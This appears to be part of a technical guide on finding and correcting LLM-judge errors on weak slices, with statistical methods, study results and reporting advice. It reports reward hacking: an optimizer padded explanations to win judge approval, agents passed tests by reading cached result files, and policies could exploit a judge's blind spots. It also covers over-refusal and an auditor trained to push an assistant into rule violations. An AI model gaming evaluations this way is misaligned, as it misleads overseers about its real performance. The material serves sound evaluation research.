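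In at least one documented case, an over-rewarded feature spread in large commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes mentions about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The habit still spread to other modes. The case confirms that a small slice can affect the whole model. It also shows that any ranking is limited to the features analysts think to list, and few would have thought to list goblins.

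## Correcting or replacing the judge on a weak slice

A developer who finds a weak slice can, in roughly increasing order of cost, change the judge's prompt, give the judge a reference answer, adjust its scores statistically, pay people to label the slice, or stop using the judge's verdicts on that slice to reward the policy. Each option needs a check on fresh labels from the slice, because a change can raise overall agreement while agreement on the slice stays the same or gets worse.

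### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, and it suits cases where the judge can do the task but applies the wrong standard. Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judges. The table compares a plain prompt with two of these methods. "Reasoning" asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. "Combined" also adds a rubric, runs each pair in both orders, and records a tie if the two verdicts conflict. The figures show agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In the LLMBar pairs, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

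| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

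On MT-Bench, the combined prompt clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o or Gemini Pro. On LLMBar, it lowered three judges' scores by 7 to 13 points. Every LLMBar pair has one better answer, so a tie always counts as an error, and judging each pair twice turns some correct verdicts into ties. A developer who adopted the combined prompt because of its MT-Bench results could therefore make the judge less accurate on a slice of clear-cut pairs.

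Reducing one bias may not reduce another. The reasoning prompt cut Claude's bias towards Markdown from 68 points to 49, but none of the strategies consistently reduced length bias across the judges.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt has helped a little. In the 2026 study *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, adding 20 examples raised a judge's alignment with human marks from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test set had only ten answers, and the judge was still too strict on completeness. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 80 examples and saw only marginal gains.

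Tuning a prompt can also fit it too closely to a handful of items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that marks code repositories from 1 to 5. With the same prompt, the judge gave exactly the reference mark on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. These figures correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so if the full set includes the tuning directories, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

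The labels may explain part of the fall, since senior engineers marked only 15 of the 54 directories and a model tuned to their marks labeled the rest. The sample is also small, so even without any tuning, 12 out of 15 has a 95% interval from 55% to 93%.

Wahi's team also rewrote the rubric four times, with stricter definitions and caps on the mark for known defects. Agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, never exceeding where it started. It reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its rationale before its mark. Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output works better than advising the judge what to value. The evidence for this is thin, because at 51.9% the judge got only three more directories right than it did with the original prompt.

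A held-out set from the same slice guards against overfitting. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used two sets of 30 items, and annotators labelled the second only after the researchers had finalized the prompt. A judge had to reach a kappa of 0.70 on both sets, with at most 15% false positives among the cases it labelled as lying. A set of 30 items would usually reveal a drop as large as the one in Wahi's case, but it would not usually reveal a drop of 10 points.

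### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer helps when the question has a definite answer that the judge can't find reliably, as in the MT-Bench mathematics test. It fails when good answers can differ from the reference. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, an AI agent and a human reviewer flagged the same clause for different, equally valid reasons. The judge gave the agent a failing grade because the agent's explanation lacked a phrase the reviewer had used.

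A system being optimized can exploit this rigidity. Wahi's team used a program that rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the agent's score. The program learned to pad every explanation with terms the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects.

Wrong references do more harm. A data-loading bug marked some illegal clauses as acceptable, so the judge penalised the agent for flagging them, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt. The references also need to stay hidden from the agent. In one test, agents passed all 47 cases when they could open cached result files and 68% when they had no file access.

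### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration fits a mapping from the judge's scores to human verdicts without changing the judge. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with their Bridge regression, using 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels and averaging over six judges and ten random samples of each size. On both Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, the recalibrated verdicts beat the raw ones on accuracy and on two measures of how well the stated probabilities matched people's choices. Bridge did at least as well as a simple logistic regression, which also beat the raw verdicts.

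These tests used Bridge without any feature terms. That version can correct faults that affect all items, such as overconfidence, but it gives the same verdict to any two pairs with the same judge score, even if only one pair includes a refusal. To correct a weak slice, the analyst has to add a term for it. Suppose the judge gives a needless refusal a 60% chance of winning and people choose such refusals 15% of the time. The log odds are 0.41 and −1.73, so the term is the difference between them, −2.14. If the judge gives another needless refusal a 90% chance, the term lowers it to 51%.

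The term moves every refusal by the same amount, so it can't separate the refusals the judge overrated from those it rated correctly. If the judge's scores within the slice are unrelated to people's choices, recalibration can do no better than return the human average for every pair.

A recalibration can also stop working when the policy changes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted one on a single policy's answers and tested it on others. It worked for similar policies but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by an average of 0.31 compared with the reference scores. Those scores came from GPT-5 rather than human raters, so the experiment tests only whether a calibration transfers between policies.

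### Correcting a slice's estimate

If the aim is only to measure something about a slice, such as how often people would prefer the longer answer, a small human sample is enough to remove the judge's bias. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It accepts that the judge is biased, measures the bias on labelled items and subtracts it, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does for rankings of documents. The estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is

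corrected share = judge's share on n unlabelled pairs − (judge's share − human share on m labelled pairs)

The term in brackets is the signed gap. If the labelled pairs are a random sample of the slice, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m)

where p is the judge's share, d the disagreement rate and g the signed gap. The hypothetical example below has two slices, each with 1,000 unlabelled and 100 labelled pairs.

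| | Very long answer | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses it, unlabelled pairs | 80% | 58% |
| Judge chooses it, labelled pairs | 81% | 60% |
| Humans choose it, labelled pairs | 61% | 15% |
| Disagreement rate | 22% | 51% |
| Corrected share | 80 − (81 − 61) = 60% | 58 − (60 − 15) = 13% |
| Margin of the corrected share | 8.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Margin of the human labels alone | 9.6 points | 7.0 points |

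Adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels makes the estimate slightly more precise for long answers but much less precise for refusals, where the judge's choices are almost unrelated to people's. This loss of precision is likely on weak slices.

A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which is close to zero when the judge is uninformative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the result is then worth:

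m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between judge and human, and N is the total number of pairs. In the example, ρ² is 0.31 for long answers and 0.03 for refusals, so the 100 labels are equivalent to about 139 for long answers and 103 for refusals. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and using only the human labels when it is below about 0.2. The other advice is to collect at least 30 random human labels per condition (here, per slice) and to tune the judge on separate data.

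The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, significance tests on raw judge scores gave the most false findings when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a level often called almost perfect. This is probably because a small bias in a consistent judge looks like a real difference.

### A corrected estimate does not repair a reward

Prediction-powered inference can show that people choose needless refusals about 15% of the time, but not which refusals they would choose. Training requires a reward for every answer, and those rewards still come from the judge's original verdicts.

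*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects the reward itself. It uses a small labelled set to estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an answer, then adjusts the rewards accordingly. On a set of programming problems, this raised the accuracy of two small models from 9.0% to 10.5% and from 8.6% to 8.7%. But it uses the same two error rates for all questions, so every accepted answer still gets the same reward, whichever slice it belongs to, and that reward is still higher than any rejected answer's. Error rates that vary by question could help a weak slice, but the paper leaves these to future work.

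### Sending the slice to human raters

Human raters are the best option for a slice that is rare, easy to recognise and important, if people agree with each other on it. The cost is modest in an evaluation, but it can grow quickly in training, which also has to wait for the raters. For example, a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each produces 128,000 answers. If 3% are refusals, raters have to label 3,840 of them, but if the refusal rate rises to 20%, they have to label 25,600.

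The classifier that picks out the slice becomes part of the reward. If it misses polite, partial refusals, those still go to the judge, and a policy can earn the judge's reward by writing more of them, so someone has to read a sample of the answers the classifier did not send to the raters.

### Withholding the judge's reward

The last option is to stop using the judge's verdicts on the slice. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a case that called for this. They trained an auditor model to talk a flight-booking assistant into breaking any of 20 rules. Fixed checks detected violations of 16 rules, and a judge helped score the other four. When the researchers reran the judge, it gave the same label more than 90% of the time, so it looked reliable.

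After training, two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge agreed with them 39.6% of the time. It flagged violations in 77% of cases, while they found violations in 20%. Its flags were correct 65% of the time on one rule, 18% and 12% on two others, and 0% on the rule that the assistant must get confirmation before changing a booking. During one training run, the number of times the judge flagged a violation of that last rule rose from 133 to 302 across checkpoints, and a fixed check confirmed none of them.

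The researchers then replaced the judge with fixed checks and rescored all the auditors. The best auditors' coverage of the 20 rules fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of methods did not change. Rescoring corrected the published results but did not fix the auditor that had already learned from the false reports.

Fixed checks are a good replacement for the judge when a rule can capture the criterion, though they also make mistakes. In one of Wahi's tests, a word-overlap check rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording. Wahi recommends using both the check and the judge, so that a failed check overrides the judge's approval but the judge cannot overrule the check.

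If no rule is available, the developer has to decide what reward to give the policy instead. A reward of zero penalizes an answer if, for example, the other answers to the prompt average 0.6. To avoid pushing the policy directly either way, the developer can leave the answer out of the group's average and set its advantage to zero. The policy then learns nothing from the slice, which may be acceptable for refusals but not for a topic the model is supposed to master. Its behavior on the slice can still change, because training on other prompts can affect it.

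### Which human labels to correct towards

Correcting a judge towards human labels also imports human biases. Arena voters like long answers, and the participants in the study of technical refusals were happier with a false answer than with an honest "I don't know". A judge that learned to match them would pass these preferences on to the policy. Maia Polo and colleagues accept that some gaps between judges and people may reflect human bias. They reply that Bridge can use individual votes, a consensus or another standard as its reference.

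The right target therefore depends on the slice. An answer key works for factual questions, and ratings from the intended readers work for tone and layout. Trained clinicians are a better reference than the public for judging whether a reply endorses a user's view of who is to blame. The written policy is the target for requests that the developer forbids.

This only partly answers the objection, because an analyst who chooses the reference after seeing the gaps can pick whichever one makes the judge look best. Recording the choice for each slice before collecting labels is safer. When slices use different references, overall agreement no longer measures agreement with any one group of people, which is another reason to publish the slices separately.

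### Re-checking during training

A correction that works at the start of training can fail later, as the policy's answers change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) measured such a failure on customer-service conversations. They kept the judge model fixed, repeatedly retuned its prompt on a stream of 500 items, and changed the mix of human scores after item 214. In one setting, the tuned prompt's error was 58% lower than the untuned prompt's before the change and 12% higher just after it. Later retuning brought the error to 25% below the untuned prompt's.

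During training, a developer can run the following check at regular intervals:

1. Draw new answers from the current policy to a random sample of training prompts.
2. Sort them with the original slice definitions and record the rate of each watched feature.
3. Have people label a random sample from each watched slice, plus a few answers from outside them to catch new problems.
4. Recalculate the signed gaps and, if a recalibration is in use, test whether its average error is still near zero.
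5. Stop if any figure passes a limit set before training began.

Some limits can be checked without human labels. If 3% of answers are needless refusals at the start, the limit might be 6%, and 2,000 answers are enough to estimate a rate of 6% to within about one percentage point. Limits on the signed gap need more care because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, just as testing many slices does. With ten checks, testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

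Kleinkop and colleagues also tested a trigger that retuned the prompt whenever the average error over recent items passed a limit. With a window of 20 items and a strict limit, the overall error was 0.47 marks, compared with 0.53 when retuning on a fixed schedule. The trigger retuned the prompt more often and needed an immediate human score for every item, which a training run will rarely have.

When training exceeds a limit, the developer should go back to the last checkpoint within the limit, correct or withhold the reward, and resume from there. Correcting the judge alone is not enough, because the policy has already learned the behavior the judge wrongly rewarded.

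### What to report

A validation should report the same figures for every slice, including those where the judge did well. The figures for the two slices in the earlier example might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Very long answer | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement | 78% (69% to 85%) | 49% (39% to 59%) |
| Human baseline | 75% | 88% |
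| Signed gap | +20 points (12 to 28) | +45 points (34 to 56) |
| Source of human labels | Users, one vote per pair; three raters on 30 pairs | Users, one vote per pair; three raters on 30 pairs |
| Policy's rate for the feature | 20% | 3% |

In the human baseline, people agree with each other more on refusals than on long answers, so refusals are not simply harder to judge. The policy's rate shows how much material is available for training, and it needs a date or a checkpoint because it will change.

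Arawjo's checklist adds the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, how the researchers sampled items for labelling and recruited raters, and which correction they applied. Under the checklist, researchers also provide evidence that nobody tuned the judge on the items used to test it. If Wahi's team had published only the 80% from the tuning directories, readers could not have seen the problem.
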